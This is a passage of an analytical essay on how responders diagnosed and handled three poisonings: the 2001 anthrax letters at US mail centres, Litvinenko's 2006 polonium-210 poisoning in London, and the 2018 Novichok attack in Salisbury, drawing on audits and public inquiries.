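One of Daschle's staff opened the letter in the Hart Senate Office Building on Monday 15 October. It said the powder inside was anthrax, and a test soon came back positive. First responders and people in that office and the one next to it received nasal swabs and three days of antibiotics. Officials soon closed part of the building and then the rest. Also on 15 October, New Jersey's state epidemiologist told workers at Trenton that their chance of catching anthrax through an unopened envelope was "infinitesimal".

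By 17 October the Postal Service knew that the Senate mailroom had tested positive. Daschle's letter was presumably still sealed when it passed through the mailroom, so the result suggested that spores had escaped from it. The Postal Service arranged tests at Brentwood, although CDC thought them unnecessary.

On 18 October CDC confirmed cutaneous anthrax in a New Jersey letter carrier, and the Postal Service closed its Trenton facility within hours. (The 2003 audit of the public health response dates the closure to 19 October.) CDC had not at first recommended closing the whole building, because it reserved that step for inhalational cases. New Jersey's health department asked for the closure so that it could test the site. At Brentwood, also on 18 October, a local hazardous materials team ran two quick tests, and both were negative. The Postmaster General held a press conference in the building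 with a senior FBI official and assured workers that they were not at risk of inhalational anthrax. One of the two men who later died sought medical help the same day.

An Army laboratory was meanwhile examining the powder for the FBI. CDC heard the laboratory's first, general impressions on 15 October, when a laboratory scientist called the spores "weaponized". The laboratory withdrew the word the next day. On 19 October it gave the FBI more specific information relevant to the risk for people who had handled the letter. Nobody from CDC or the Postal Service was at the briefing, and CDC asked the FBI for the information the same day. The FBI told GAO that it had passed the results on by 22 October, but CDC's liaison officer remembered receiving them on the 24th, and GAO could not establish which account was right.

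On Saturday 20 October a CDC doctor toured Brentwood with the plant manager and wore no protective clothing, which reassured the manager. By then CDC had known for a day that one of the building's workers might have inhalational anthrax. According to postal officials, CDC advised them that they had no reason to close Brentwood until tests confirmed such a case. Tests confirmed the case on Sunday morning. The Postal Service closed the mail-processing floor, and the city's health department started handing out antibiotics that afternoon, nine days after Daschle's letter had passed through. On Monday, laboratory results from samples taken on the 18th showed that the building was contaminated.

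The amount of evidence that health authorities had before they offered antibiotics varied from place to place:

| Place | What prompted the offer | First offer |
|---|---|---|
| Boca Raton post office, Florida | Suspicion that a letter had carried the spores | 12 October |
| Senate offices, Washington | Visible powder and a positive test | 15 October |
| Trenton mail centre, New Jersey | Confirmed cutaneous case in a postal worker | 19 October |
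| Brentwood mail centre, Washington | Confirmed inhalational case in a postal worker | 21 October |
| Morgan mail centre, New York | Positive samples from the building | 24 October |
| Wallingford mail centre, Connecticut | Confirmed inhalational case in a postal customer | 21 November |

Even at Trenton, workers got the drugs that quickly only because the local mayor intervened. Late on a Friday afternoon, state health officials had told them to consult their own doctors. The mayor disagreed and arranged for a hospital to start treating them at once.

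### Whether anybody already knew

GAO concluded that the agencies did not have the critical information until after Brentwood closed. Critics often cite a Canadian defence study as evidence that relevant research existed. If CDC had known of such research in the first half of October, it would have had reason to question its advice about sealed letters. Neither the audit of the public health response nor the later audit of the mail centres mentions the study, so they do not show whether CDC received it in time, or at all.

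CDC might have overlooked a study sent to it. Its officials told GAO that nobody at the agency was responsible for collecting and analysing all the incoming data, and that few people had time to read their e-mail. Before the attacks, CDC had not compiled the scientific literature on anthrax or a nationwide list of outside experts, so its staff had to do both during the emergency.

Some Brentwood workers thought their own experience should have been enough warning. They knew that sorting machines squeeze letters at high speed and raise a lot of paper dust, and they took this as a sign that mail leaks. For years staff had cleaned the machines with compressed air, a practice the Postal Service restricted on 16 October and banned ten days later. The workers also pointed out that anyone who legally mails infectious material must pack it in several protective layers, whereas these spores had travelled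 in ordinary envelopes.

Dusty machines do not prove that a sealed letter can cause inhalational anthrax, and the workers may have put the argument together only afterwards. GAO does not report that anybody presented it to CDC before Brentwood closed. The argument would at least have been a good reason to test the building sooner. Postal managers told the auditors that they had struggled to explain their operations to CDC officials, who knew little about how the mail worked, and the two groups had apparently not combined their knowledge of anthrax and sorting machines.

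New Jersey also did not learn in time what Florida had done. The state epidemiologist who had reassured Trenton's workers learned only from a CDC publication a year later that Florida had given postal workers antibiotics on 12 October, and that preliminary tests there had been positive the next day. He told the auditors that, had he known, New Jersey would very likely have started testing Trenton immediately. It might also have urged the Postal Service to close the building and offered antibiotics to the workers most at risk. Florida's officials had acted before the scientific question was settled, and knowing this would have been useful to New Jersey even without an answer to that question.

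### How guidance reached doctors and local officials

Doctors knew they had no experience of anthrax and were afraid of missing a case. Hospitals in one affected area saw an influx of people with flu-like symptoms every day and wanted to know how to tell anthrax from flu. The local hospital association set up daily conference calls to collect questions for CDC and agree on consistent answers.

Local health departments tried faxes, e-mail, websites, CD-ROMs and telephone hotlines, but none reached everybody. Many private doctors had no e-mail or internet access, and some departments lacked doctors' current telephone numbers. Officials in one state realised they had no direct way to contact dermatologists, the specialists most likely to see cutaneous anthrax. Other responders also had trouble getting information, and one fire department waited weeks for its health department's protocol on what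 protective equipment to wear to a suspected anthrax incident.

CDC's own channels also had gaps. Its electronic alert network reached every state health department, but only 13 states had connected all their local departments to it. Its bulletin came out weekly, and the 26 October issue was two days out of date when it appeared. Staff also had to clear guidance internally before releasing it, which took time. Small groups of CDC experts wrote the guidance and had to revise it as new findings came in daily.

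CDC broadcast a course on anthrax for clinicians on 18 October, repeated it four days later and broadcast a second part on 1 November. It estimates that more than a million medical professionals took part in its anthrax training during the outbreak, while only 12,000 had completed its bioterrorism courses beforehand. The first broadcast went out three days before CDC withdrew its reassurance about sealed letters, so a doctor who watched it may have learned what anthrax looked like while still believing that postal workers were unlikely to have it.

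The criminal investigation restricted information further. Officials in one area could not get details about the spores from the FBI because they had no security clearance, and they told GAO that those details might have changed their response. A laboratory director said the investigation limited what he could tell clinicians about test results. The Army laboratory needed the FBI's approval to discuss its findings with anyone. The director of Washington's health department, who was responsible for Brentwood's workers, first learned from a newspaper that somebody had described the spores as "weaponized".

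### Why postal workers felt that officials had treated them worse

GAO's auditors interviewed union representatives from all five mail centres and representatives of a group of former Brentwood workers. The interviews explain the complaints but do not show how many workers shared them, because the auditors did not survey the workforce.

Brentwood's workers compared themselves with the staff on Capitol Hill, who had received nasal swabs and antibiotics within hours while the mail centre stayed open. A swab cannot diagnose anthrax or rule it out, but a Postal Service bulletin had wrongly suggested that it could, and journalists kept calling it a test. When health officials hesitated to swab postal workers, some took it as further evidence of unequal treatment. Postal workers were also suspicious because most of them got doxycycline, while Senate staff had been given ciprofloxacin, which the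 press called the best treatment. CDC had changed its recommendation after finding that doxycycline worked equally well against this strain and was cheaper and easier to obtain, but it did not explain these reasons well.

In December, as people were finishing the 60 days of antibiotics that CDC had recommended, the agency told them that they might want to consider another 40 days. Its experts had disagreed all along about how long treatment should last, but CDC had not made that uncertainty clear to the public. It also offered the anthrax vaccine, which regulators had not approved for people who had already been exposed. The extra paperwork and monitoring made some workers feel like "guinea pigs".

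Managers at the Wallingford centre in Connecticut told workers in December 2001 that tests had found "trace" amounts of anthrax on sorting machines, and later that one machine had a "concentration". They did not give workers the figures, which showed that this machine was heavily contaminated, until nine months later, although a union leader had asked for all the centre's results in January and February. Connecticut's chief epidemiologist had assured managers that the figures did not mean any additional risk, and nobody at the centre fell ill. But union representatives said the mild wording had led many workers to stop their antibiotics early or never take them. According to GAO, the federal workplace safety agency warned the Postal Service that poor communication about health risks could lead to "fear and mistrust".

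Relations between postal workers and their managers had been bad for decades, so some suspicion was likely whatever CDC did. The suspicion at Brentwood that managers did not care about their workers seems partly unfair, because the Postal Service had asked for swabs and medication for them before the building closed, and public health officials told it that neither was necessary. Two union leaders testified to Congress on 30 October that the Postal Service had acted in good faith on medical advice.

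### Whether the best knowledge of the day is a good enough defence

CDC maintains that it followed the best available science. It objected when a draft of the 2004 audit called its views "assumptions", and it stressed that nobody had dealt with an attack like this before. For 15 October the defence is fairly convincing. The Senate office had a visible powder and a positive test, while Brentwood had neither. Different people were also in charge, with the Attending Physician of Congress making the decisions on Capitol Hill and the Postal Service making them at Brentwood on CDC's advice. GAO attributes the different responses to these circumstances.

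The defence becomes weaker over the following days. On 18 October CDC knew that a postal worker had caught cutaneous anthrax, apparently from unopened mail. On the 19th it knew that a Brentwood worker might have the inhalational form, but it waited for confirmation before recommending antibiotics there. In the same week, Capitol Hill employees from outside the Hart Building could get three days of antibiotics by asking for them. Nothing in the audits suggests that officials cared less about postal workers, but the workers were right that they had to wait for stronger proof than Capitol Hill employees did.

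Officials who demand less proof will act on more false alarms. In the weeks after the first attack, the postal inspectors alone received more than 7,000 reports of hoaxes, threats and suspicious items, and nearly 300 postal buildings had to be evacuated. The antibiotics had side effects and a closed mail centre disrupts many other people's lives, so the director of Palm Beach County's health department understated the risks of responding immediately by saying that the only one was criticism for wasting public money. However, officials could have offered the drugs to Brentwood's 2,490 workers after 15 October without responding to every white powder in the country, because they knew which letter was contaminated and which building had processed it.

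Both agencies later said they would have acted differently if they had understood the risk. A senior CDC scientist admitted to Congress in July 2002 that the agency "clearly did not know what we did not know". CDC also said it had not grasped the significance of some of the information it did receive, or how much a deliberate attack can differ from a natural outbreak. An attacker can change methods between one letter and the next, so the good health of postal workers in New York was weak evidence that those in Washington were safe.

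The Postal Service has since closed buildings on much weaker evidence. In November 2003 it closed 11 around Washington after a preliminary positive air test at a Navy mail facility, and reopened them within two days when further tests were negative. CDC's published guidance still stated in 2004 that cutaneous cases alone did not justify closing a building, although CDC officials told the auditors that they would now probably recommend closure unless they had good reason to think the building safe.

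A former director of Washington's health department told the auditors that CDC's recommendations had been sound given the science of the time but "had left the Brentwood workers unprotected". In its comments on the draft, CDC quoted his statement as a more accurate description than the auditors' own.

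## Alexander Litvinenko, 2006: a clinical case report and a public inquiry

Alexander Litvinenko, a former officer in Russia's security service, the FSB, fled to London in 2000 and became a fierce public critic of Vladimir Putin. On 1 November 2006 he swallowed polonium-210, a radioactive metal, and he died 22 days later. The Litvinenko Inquiry, chaired by Sir Robert Owen, concluded in January 2016 that two Russian acquaintances had deliberately poisoned him at a London hotel. Unlike the doctors in Tokyo, who had to treat hundreds of people within hours, Litvinenko's doctors had one patient, almost three weeks and the help of leading specialists, but they still didn't know what had poisoned him when he died.

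The doctors published their account in a medical journal in 2016. Both they and Owen wrote long after the cause was known, but Owen also had the hospital notes, which staff wrote while they were still guessing, and he heard evidence from the two haematologists (specialists in blood diseases) who had been in charge. His chapter on the illness sets out what happened and does not judge whether anyone should have found the cause sooner. John Henry, a toxicologist who influenced the diagnosis, died in 2007, so nobody could question him about the statements he gave to the police.

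### From a stomach infection to bone marrow failure

Litvinenko started vomiting in the early hours of 2 November. The following night his wife, Marina, called an ambulance. The crew thought he probably had a bug or flu and advised him to stay at home. By the afternoon he was in pain and had bloody diarrhoea. A Russian doctor who visited him suspected food poisoning or an infection and said he should go to hospital. Barnet Hospital in north London admitted him with gastroenteritis and mild dehydration.

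The diagnosis fitted his symptoms, and the first blood tests confirmed that he was dehydrated. He started taking the antibiotic ciprofloxacin on 4 November. His stools later tested positive for a toxin from *Clostridium difficile*, a common cause of diarrhoea in hospital patients, so the doctors had evidence of an infection.

Over the first week, Litvinenko's counts of white cells and of platelets, which help blood to clot, fell to abnormal levels. The doctors first suspected a reaction to a drug. A few days after his admission, his hair began to fall out. Andres Virchis, a haematologist who took over his care on 13 November, thought that neither gastroenteritis nor ciprofloxacin could explain his condition.

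Marina Litvinenko had suspected poison almost from the start. She raised it with the Russian doctor, probably on 3 November, and with the hospital consultant, Dean Creer, around 9 November. She told Creer that her husband knew dangerous people who had poisoned and killed a friend of theirs. He replied that the symptoms were common and that deliberate poisoning was unlikely.

He would have been right about almost any other patient. But Litvinenko had entered hospital under the English name he took when Britain granted him asylum, and the staff did not learn who he was for some days. *Diagnosis and treatment of polonium poisoning* (2009), a clinical review, calls the diagnosis very difficult when doctors do not know that the patient has been exposed, because gut infections and drug reactions look so similar. The Litvinenkos could not have named the poison, but if the hospital had known his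 history on the first day, it might have consulted toxicologists earlier.

### The radiation check on 15 November

Litvinenko reminded Virchis of a leukaemia patient who had received intensive chemotherapy and whole-body radiation before a bone marrow transplant. The hospital notes record a request for the radiology department to check for radioactive poisons. A Geiger counter test on 15 November detected nothing.

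Virchis had thought of the right class of agent eight days before his patient died, without needing to know anything about polonium. He relied on what he had seen in his own specialty, as Ishimatsu had in Tokyo when he recognised nerve agent poisoning from having treated pesticide poisoning. The 2009 review describes early vomiting followed by hair loss and bone marrow failure as typical of acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a high dose of radiation. Litvinenko had all three by the time he left Barnet on 17 November.

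The Geiger counter was the wrong instrument for detecting Litvinenko's poison. Radioactive substances can emit alpha, beta and gamma radiation, and Geiger counters detect beta and gamma, as the physicist Norman Dombey explains in *Death of a Dissident* in the London Review of Books. Polonium-210 emits almost only alpha particles, which are stopped by a thin layer of matter such as skin, so the radiation destroying Litvinenko's bone marrow did not reach a detector outside his body. A negative reading could rule out some radioactive poisons, but not all.

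Nothing in Owen's account of that week suggests that anyone pointed this out. The negative result reassured people about a danger that was present, much as the two negative quick tests at the Brentwood mail centre had. Readings at the next hospital were also negative. Geoff Bellingan, who directed critical care there, told Popular Science that once staff had excluded gamma radiation, the list of possible poisons was very long.

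### Five days of suspected thallium poisoning

On 16 November the poisons unit at Guy's Hospital in London reported preliminary results suggesting poisoning by thallium, a toxic metal. Litvinenko had an abnormal level of it in his blood, and it would explain his hair loss. That evening doctors at Barnet began giving him Prussian blue, a pigment that binds thallium. His bone marrow now contained no recognisable normal blood-forming cells. Virchis considered a transplant and discussed it with University College Hospital, where Litvinenko was transferred late on 17 November.

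Litvinenko said he had felt much better since starting Prussian blue, which at first seemed to confirm the diagnosis of thallium poisoning. Henry, an internationally known expert on rare poisons, examined him on 18 November and agreed that it was thallium. His opinion was not fully independent, because a friend of Litvinenko's had told Henry by telephone the day before that the poison was thallium. The improvement did not last, and Litvinenko began vomiting blood and developed an irregular heartbeat.

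By 20 November, Amit Nathwani, the haematologist in charge at the new hospital, had several reasons to doubt that thallium was the cause. Litvinenko's thallium level was abnormal but too low to indicate poisoning. His nerves showed no significant damage, although thallium typically causes painful nerve damage in the limbs. *Selected Political Criminal Poisonings in the Years 1978–2020* recommends using this sign to tell thallium poisoning from polonium poisoning. He was also short of every type of blood cell. His kidneys were failing, which Nathwani could put down to infection and bone marrow failure, but it was more surprising that his liver was getting worse.

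Guy's tested another urine sample and advised the hospital to continue Prussian blue but also to look for other causes. On 21 November the Guy's toxicologist, Dr Dargan, told Nathwani that the unit did not think Litvinenko had thallium poisoning. Very few agents damage the bone marrow and the lining of the gut while sparing the nerves. Dargan suggested investigating radioactive substances and gave Nathwani the contact details of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). The hospital pharmacist had also suggested radioactive substances or chemotherapy drugs as possible causes that day. Litvinenko's heart stopped twice during the night, and staff revived him. His doctors stopped the Prussian blue on 22 November.

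Owen's account does not suggest that the drug harmed Litvinenko. The thallium diagnosis may have caused a delay, but the doctors kept checking it against his condition, and within five days the unit that had proposed it withdrew it.

### The Atomic Weapons Establishment

AWE, which develops and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, received samples partly because of Dargan's advice, but on Owen's account the immediate cause was a television interview. On 21 November Henry wrongly told reporters outside the hospital that the poison was radioactive thallium. A detective who saw the interview suggested to a superior that the police should check for radioactivity, and they sent blood and urine to AWE's site at Aldermaston.

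The samples arrived that evening, and AWE tested them overnight. It first checked for gamma rays, which polonium-210 emits in a tiny fraction of its decays, according to Chemistry World's *Anonymous forensic investigators and chemists tracked trail left by dissident's killers*. The urine gave a small signal at polonium's characteristic energy.

On 22 November, AWE staff discussed the result with police officers, forensic scientists and Nicholas Gent of Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. They thought the signal came from the plastic bottle that had held the urine. Gent presented five possible causes of the illness, including a source of radiation inside the body. An internal source fitted the signal, but those present considered it unlikely. AWE asked for another litre of urine for a more sensitive test.

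That sample arrived in the early afternoon of 23 November. AWE counted the alpha particles it gave off and confirmed polonium. According to Owen, the police received the result between about 3 and 5 p.m. Popular Science puts the confirmation at about 6 p.m. and says the news took several more hours to reach the hospital. Litvinenko's heart stopped for the last time at 8.51 p.m., and a doctor pronounced him dead half an hour later.

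Owen concluded that the cause became clear only several hours before Litvinenko died, in a passage quoted by UK Human Rights Blog's *Litvinenko* (2016). The doctors' published account dates the confirmation to after his death. Some accounts say instead that his doctors knew the cause on the evening of 22 November. Somebody may have mentioned the first signal to them, but Owen's chronology does not record it, and that day's meeting had just attributed the signal to the bottle.

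There is also a story that AWE solved the case by luck. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopaedia, the BBC reported that a scientist who had worked on Britain's early atomic bomb programme happened to overhear a discussion of the small signal and recognised it as polonium. Such a scientist could plausibly have been there, since Dombey told Troitsky Variant, a Russian science newspaper, that Aldermaston knew polonium from its work in the 1950s and 1960s. But Owen's account of the tests does not mention the overheard conversation, and Dombey's essay says only that Aldermaston suspected polonium when it detected a weak gamma signal of the right energy. Even if the story is true, it does not show that the diagnosis depended on chance, because another scientist could have looked that energy up.

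### Who had the missing knowledge

Marie and Pierre Curie had announced the discovery of polonium in 1898, and its physics was in textbooks. A medical physicist could have explained why a negative Geiger reading did not rule out an alpha emitter. *Polonium-210 as a poison*, which appeared within months of Litvinenko's death, could draw on published human and animal data about what polonium does in the body. Few people knew this literature well. According to Times Higher Education's *There was nothing anyone working on the case could say*, Nick Priest had worked with polonium at the National Radiological Protection Board in the 1970s and 1980s, and journalists suddenly wanted his views.

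Doctors had almost no descriptions of polonium poisoning in people to go by. Dombey names two researchers who worked with polonium in the 1920s, Nobus Yamada and Sonia Cotelle, as its earliest known victims. Yamada fainted soon after returning to Japan from the Curies' laboratory and died 18 months later. In 1927 the Curies' daughter Irène wrote that Cotelle had stomach problems and was losing her hair extremely fast. A doctor in Barnet was unlikely to have read about either case.

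Dombey also wonders whether polonium killed two men in Russia in 2004. One of them, Roman Tsepov, seemed to have food poisoning, improved briefly and then lost most of his white blood cells. Nobody established why he died. If Dombey's suspicion is right, doctors in St Petersburg saw a very similar illness two years before Litvinenko's and could not tell colleagues abroad what it was.

Hospitals could not run the decisive test, but laboratories besides AWE could. The Health Protection Agency, England's public health body at the time, already had a method for measuring polonium in food and environmental samples, and it adapted this for urine soon after the diagnosis. *Collateral contamination concomitant to the polonium-210 poisoning of Mr Alexander Litvinenko*, by Harrison, Smith and colleagues, reports that the agency checked its results with five laboratories in the UK and eight elsewhere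 in Europe. More than a dozen laboratories could therefore measure polonium once they knew to look for it. On 15 November, Barnet had nobody to say that the Geiger reading settled little and that a urine sample should go to a specialist laboratory.

### Whether he could have survived

After Litvinenko's death, John Harrison, a radiation scientist, measured the polonium in tissue samples, estimated how much Litvinenko had swallowed, and calculated the radiation dose to each organ. He told the inquiry that death was "the inevitable outcome" of the doses to the bone marrow, kidneys and liver. He and his colleagues reached the same conclusion in a fuller reconstruction in 2017. The transplant that Virchis had considered could have replaced only the bone marrow.

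This does not fully answer whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved him, because Harrison calculated the doses that Litvinenko received without any treatment to remove the polonium. Chelating agents, drugs that bind metals and help the body excrete them, are one such treatment. According to the 2009 review, they are likely to help in polonium poisoning, mainly on the evidence of animal experiments, though some of them also increased radioactivity in certain sensitive organs.

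The best human evidence on chelation for polonium comes from a contaminated person whom Harrison, Smith and colleagues call X. Doctors in Russia began giving X the chelating agent Unithiol on 2 December 2006, at least a month after the exposure. X excreted about 15 times as much polonium in urine, and about four times as much in faeces, as the researchers predicted from their models for an untreated person. But the drug prevented less than 10% of the total radiation dose, mainly because treatment started so late. This evidence comes from comparing one patient with a model, but it suggests that chelation must start early to do much good.

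To count as early, Litvinenko's treatment would have had to start in the first days. His doctors estimate that he received fatal doses over only a few days, while he still appeared to have a stomach infection. One of the pathologists told the inquiry that his intake was far above known limits of survival, so even immediate treatment would probably have failed. A correct diagnosis on 15 November would almost certainly have come too late. It would have added a chelating agent to his care, but the review also stresses transfusions and the treatment of infections, both of which his doctors gave him without knowing what the poison was.

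### Tracing contaminated places and people

AWE's result came too late to help Litvinenko, but it allowed the people who handled his body to protect themselves. Pathologists wore special protective suits for the post-mortem on 1 December, which one of them described as among the most dangerous "ever undertaken in the Western world". Without the result, they might have taken only ordinary precautions.

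Investigators found polonium in parts of the two hospitals and in several hotels, restaurants and offices. They assessed 56 scenes in all, according to Chemistry World. Westminster City Council could clean lightly contaminated areas straight away, but workers had to clear or demolish parts of other areas and decide how to dispose of each item.

Polonium-210 harms people only if it gets inside the body. The Health Protection Agency judged that people who had only been near Litvinenko were unlikely to have taken in enough to exceed a radiation worker's annual limit, and that the original poison was much more dangerous than the traces he had spread. The hospital staff who treated him had cared for him for three weeks without knowing what he had swallowed, but they had therefore run less risk than the St. Luke's staff who breathed sarin from their patients' clothes.

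Thousands of people had worked in or visited the contaminated places, too many to test quickly. *Individual Monitoring Conducted by the Health Protection Agency* (Bailey, Birchall and colleagues, 2010) describes how the agency chose whom to test. Public health staff used questionnaires to find those at highest risk in each place and asked them for a 24-hour urine sample. If their results were low, the agency could reassure the others. The agency used the media to reach customers who had been in certain places on certain dates, and the telephone service NHS Direct asked them screening questions.

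The agency tested 753 people, about 500 of them in the first month. It found that 139 were excreting more polonium than people normally do from food. It estimated a radiation dose for each of the 139 in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that accounts for the harm radiation does. The annual limit for radiation workers is 20 mSv.

| Estimated dose | People | What the agency told them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 mSv | 86 | Of no concern |
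| 1 to 6 mSv | 36 | Of no concern |
| 6 mSv or more | 17 | Of some concern |

The highest dose was about 100 mSv. Doses of this size do not make people ill at the time but slightly raise their risk of cancer later in life. Of the 17 people in the highest-dose group, 11 had probably taken in polonium at a hotel bar, as staff or customers. Only 1% of the health care workers tested had a dose of 1 mSv or more.

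These figures cover only people the agency picked because they were at risk, so they do not show how common contamination was among everyone who visited the same places. The dose estimates are also rough, because inhaled polonium gives about ten times the dose of the same amount swallowed, and the agency often could not tell which had happened. It first assumed that people had inhaled all of it, then individually examined every case estimated above 1 mSv.

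Some of the 139 may have eaten a lot of seafood or other food that naturally contains polonium, but there were probably few such cases. The agency found no raised results in one group of restaurant customers, and found raised results in only 3% of overseas visitors at low or unknown risk, compared with 18.5% of everyone it tested in the UK.

Tracing was harder abroad. The agency identified 664 people from 52 countries and territories who might have been exposed, but it received urine results for only 176 of them.

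Despite the late diagnosis, the agency could still find out who had been exposed, because its test could detect a dose of about 1 mSv even several months afterwards. But the delay probably allowed more people to be exposed, since for three weeks nobody had a reason to close the hotel bar. It is unclear how many people an earlier warning would have spared. The agency's standard calculation assumed that each person had taken in all their polonium on the earliest possible date, so the estimates cannot separate people exposed on 1 November from those exposed later in the month.

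## Salisbury and Amesbury, 2018: sworn evidence to a public inquiry

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the centre of Salisbury, a city in southern England. Like Litvinenko, Skripal had been a Russian intelligence officer. Russia had convicted him of treason and in 2010 released him to Britain in a prisoner exchange. On 30 June Dawn Sturgess and her partner, Charlie Rowley, fell ill at his flat in Amesbury, seven miles from Salisbury. Neither had any connection with the Skripals, but the same Novichok had poisoned all four. Sturgess died on 8 July and the others survived.

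In March, Salisbury's responders had no experience of nerve agents. By the end of June, some of its paramedics and doctors had treated two patients, and their colleagues had heard about it. The Amesbury poisoning therefore shows how much that experience helped the city's responders recognise the next case.

The responders gave evidence to the public inquiry in late 2024, more than six years after the poisonings. Its chairman, Hughes, could check what they said against ambulance records, police logs and video from officers' body cameras. But he also had to rely on people's memories of what they had been thinking at particular hours in 2018.

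### An apparent overdose

After going to a pub and a restaurant, the Skripals sat down on a bench at about 15:45 and soon became seriously ill. The passers-by who helped them included an off-duty intensive care consultant and the chief nursing officer of the British Army. Yulia was having seizures, did not respond to anyone and could hardly breathe. Sergei was vomiting and chanting incomprehensibly. The consultant held Yulia's jaw forward to open her airway until paramedics inserted a device to keep it open. At about 17:00 two ambulances took the Skripals to Salisbury District Hospital.

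The paramedics thought an opioid overdose was the most likely cause, partly because both patients had pinpoint pupils. One paramedic gave Sergei naloxone, the opioid antidote, and saw no effect. A second paramedic then injected what he believed was another dose, but the drug was atropine, which treats nerve agent poisoning. The vials had got mixed up when somebody knocked over a bag of drugs in the rush to clear Sergei's airway. Nobody yet suspected a nerve agent. Hughes concluded that the injection could not have harmed Sergei and may have helped him.

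The hospital initially made the same diagnosis. Salisbury had a considerable opioid abuse problem at the time, and people often overdosed in the area where the Skripals had collapsed. Doctors there saw organophosphate poisoning much less often.

### Why the two poisonings look alike

Opioids and nerve agents can both cause pinpoint pupils, weak breathing, a slow heart and coma. The most useful difference is that people with nerve agent poisoning tend to sweat heavily and produce a lot of saliva and other fluids, which is not typical of an opioid overdose. Stiff muscles may also be a clue. In June, they were one reason Rowley's paramedics doubted that he had taken an ordinary overdose.

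These differences are harder to use at the scene than on paper. Hughes warns that no sign is definitive and that the signs do not necessarily appear in predictable combinations. A patient may also have both taken drugs and been poisoned with something else, as Rowley probably had.

Naloxone is a rough test for opioid overdose because it should wake a patient whose only problem is opioids. But it does not always have a visible effect, so its failure could not rule out an overdose, and in Salisbury that failure did not change the working diagnosis. The government's briefing note on what to do if naloxone fails dates from July 2018, after both poisonings.

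### A web search and seven signs out of twelve

Sergei had his driving licence in his wallet, and Yulia was carrying a Russian mobile phone. That evening police officers searched his name online and found reports that he was a former Russian intelligence officer whom Russia had convicted and exchanged. Stephen Cockroft, the intensive care consultant treating the Skripals, did a similar search and found the same. Unlike Litvinenko's doctors at Barnet, the doctors in Salisbury knew within hours who Sergei was, and this influenced how they treated both Skripals.

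Confidential records were less useful than the open web. Wiltshire Police had no record of Skripal. The duty officer at the regional counter terrorism intelligence unit said that the unit had none either and that the police should treat the incident as routine. The officer had found a note of a 2011 airport interview in which Skripal's son described his father as a retired Russian intelligence officer. He mentioned the interview to the police but not what the son had said. Ben Mant, the detective inspector in charge overnight, took some comfort from the unit's lack of interest. Hughes thought that a warning should have been available, but that its absence made little or no difference to the investigation and none to the patients' treatment, because the police and Cockroft had already found the information themselves.

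Wiltshire Police also had a CBRN-trained officer on duty, whom the inquiry calls VN005. Colleagues first consulted him about powerful opioids such as fentanyl. By the evening he thought the Skripals might have been attacked with a CBRN agent, quite likely an organophosphate, though he also considered radiation. He told Mant that the Skripals had seven of the 12 signs of nerve agent poisoning. Some of those signs presumably also occur in opioid overdoses, so having seven was a reason to worry but not enough for a diagnosis.

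A senior officer telephoned scientific advisers several times that night. They generally discounted radiation, which reassured the police, but they did not strengthen the case for an organophosphate, the danger VN005 had raised. The negative Geiger counter reading in Barnet had been similarly reassuring. Hughes found that VN005's concerns had not received the emphasis they might have.

### The officers who went into the house

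Nobody knew whether there was another victim or a dangerous substance inside Skripal's house. At about 02:00 on Monday 5 March the police decided to send in a small team to check. VN005 advised that the available protective equipment was suitable, and he went in with two others. All three wore suits, goggles, gloves, masks and overshoes. They found nobody and nothing obviously significant.

One of them, Detective Sergeant Nick Bailey, became seriously ill over the next two days and spent 16 days in hospital. When his goggles steamed up, he had pushed them higher with a glove that had already touched a contaminated surface. The glove probably protected his hand, but it carried the poison to his face or the inside of the goggles.

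Oliver Bell, the constable guarding the house, never went in. He lent the team his torch and body camera and took them back when the team came out. About 15 minutes after the team left, one of his eyes was twitching and painful, its pupil had shrunk to a pinpoint, and his head felt fuzzy. He went to hospital that night, where staff decontaminated him. VN005 lost all feeling in one finger for several days.

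Hughes considered the decision to enter the house sensible. He was not persuaded that the police would have taken greater precautions if they had paid more attention to the signs VN005 had counted, since they were already treating the incident as a possible CBRN attack and the officer who suspected a nerve agent had himself approved the equipment. That seems right, because the team had recognised the possible danger. They did not know how easily this agent could pass from a surface to a glove and from a borrowed torch back to its owner. General precautions of the kind that would have helped in Tokyo were not enough here.

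VN005 began to suspect a nerve agent on Sunday evening, before he or Bailey entered the house. Bailey's illness later confirmed how dangerous the substance was.

### Porton Down and the enzyme tests

On Monday 5 March the hospital declared a possible CBRN incident. It consulted Paul Russell, a consultant microbiologist who was not in charge of either patient but had some CBRN training. He advised staff on protective clothing and spoke to the nearby defence laboratory at Porton Down.

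By then the doctors were considering organophosphates as well as opioids. They knew who Skripal was, and some signs, including low blood pressure, a very low body temperature and absent reflexes, had lasted longer than they expected. They arranged tests of cholinesterase, the enzyme that nerve agents block. At about 04:00 on Tuesday 6 March, the results strongly suggested poisoning by an organophosphate or something similar. About 36 hours had passed since the Skripals collapsed, and more than a day since VN005 first suspected this class of agent.

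The Skripals received atropine, pralidoxime and hyoscine, a drug that acts much like atropine, and experts at Porton Down worked closely with the hospital throughout. Yulia left hospital on 9 April and Sergei on 16 May. According to Hughes, they would have died without the very high level of care they received. He meant their care as a whole, much of which involved keeping two unconscious people alive for weeks. Intensive care doctors can support a patient's breathing and circulation without knowing which poison was used, so his judgement does not show how much Porton Down's advice added.

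Porton Down has the only laboratory in Britain approved by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban. A hospital anywhere in the country could have telephoned it, so Salisbury's more unusual advantage was probably having a doctor on its staff who knew enough to make the call. The OPCW sent its own team later in March, and laboratories abroad confirmed Porton Down's identification. The confirmation mattered for the diplomatic case against Russia but came too late to guide the patients' first treatment.

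### Advice to people who had been nearby

Finding where the Skripals had come into contact with the poison took much longer than recognising its class. Doctors were keeping them in comas, so they could not tell anyone where they had been. When Yulia woke earlier than expected on 8 March, Cockroft tried to reassure her and asked whether somebody had attacked her, suggesting one way it might have happened. Hughes thought these questions clearly inappropriate, and he gave no weight to her nods and head shakes because she was sedated. Once she was well enough for a proper interview, she said she did not know how it had happened. The police did not find the main source of contamination, at the house, until mid-March.

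Hundreds of people had meanwhile visited the same pub and restaurant. On 7 March England's chief medical officer, Dame Sally Davies, said publicly that the risk to them was low. The government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, then considered whether these visitors should do anything. It could have told them to act only if they had symptoms, to wash their clothes and wipe their belongings as a precaution, or to burn everything they had taken with them. It chose washing and wiping, and Davies announced the advice on Sunday 11 March, a week after the poisoning.

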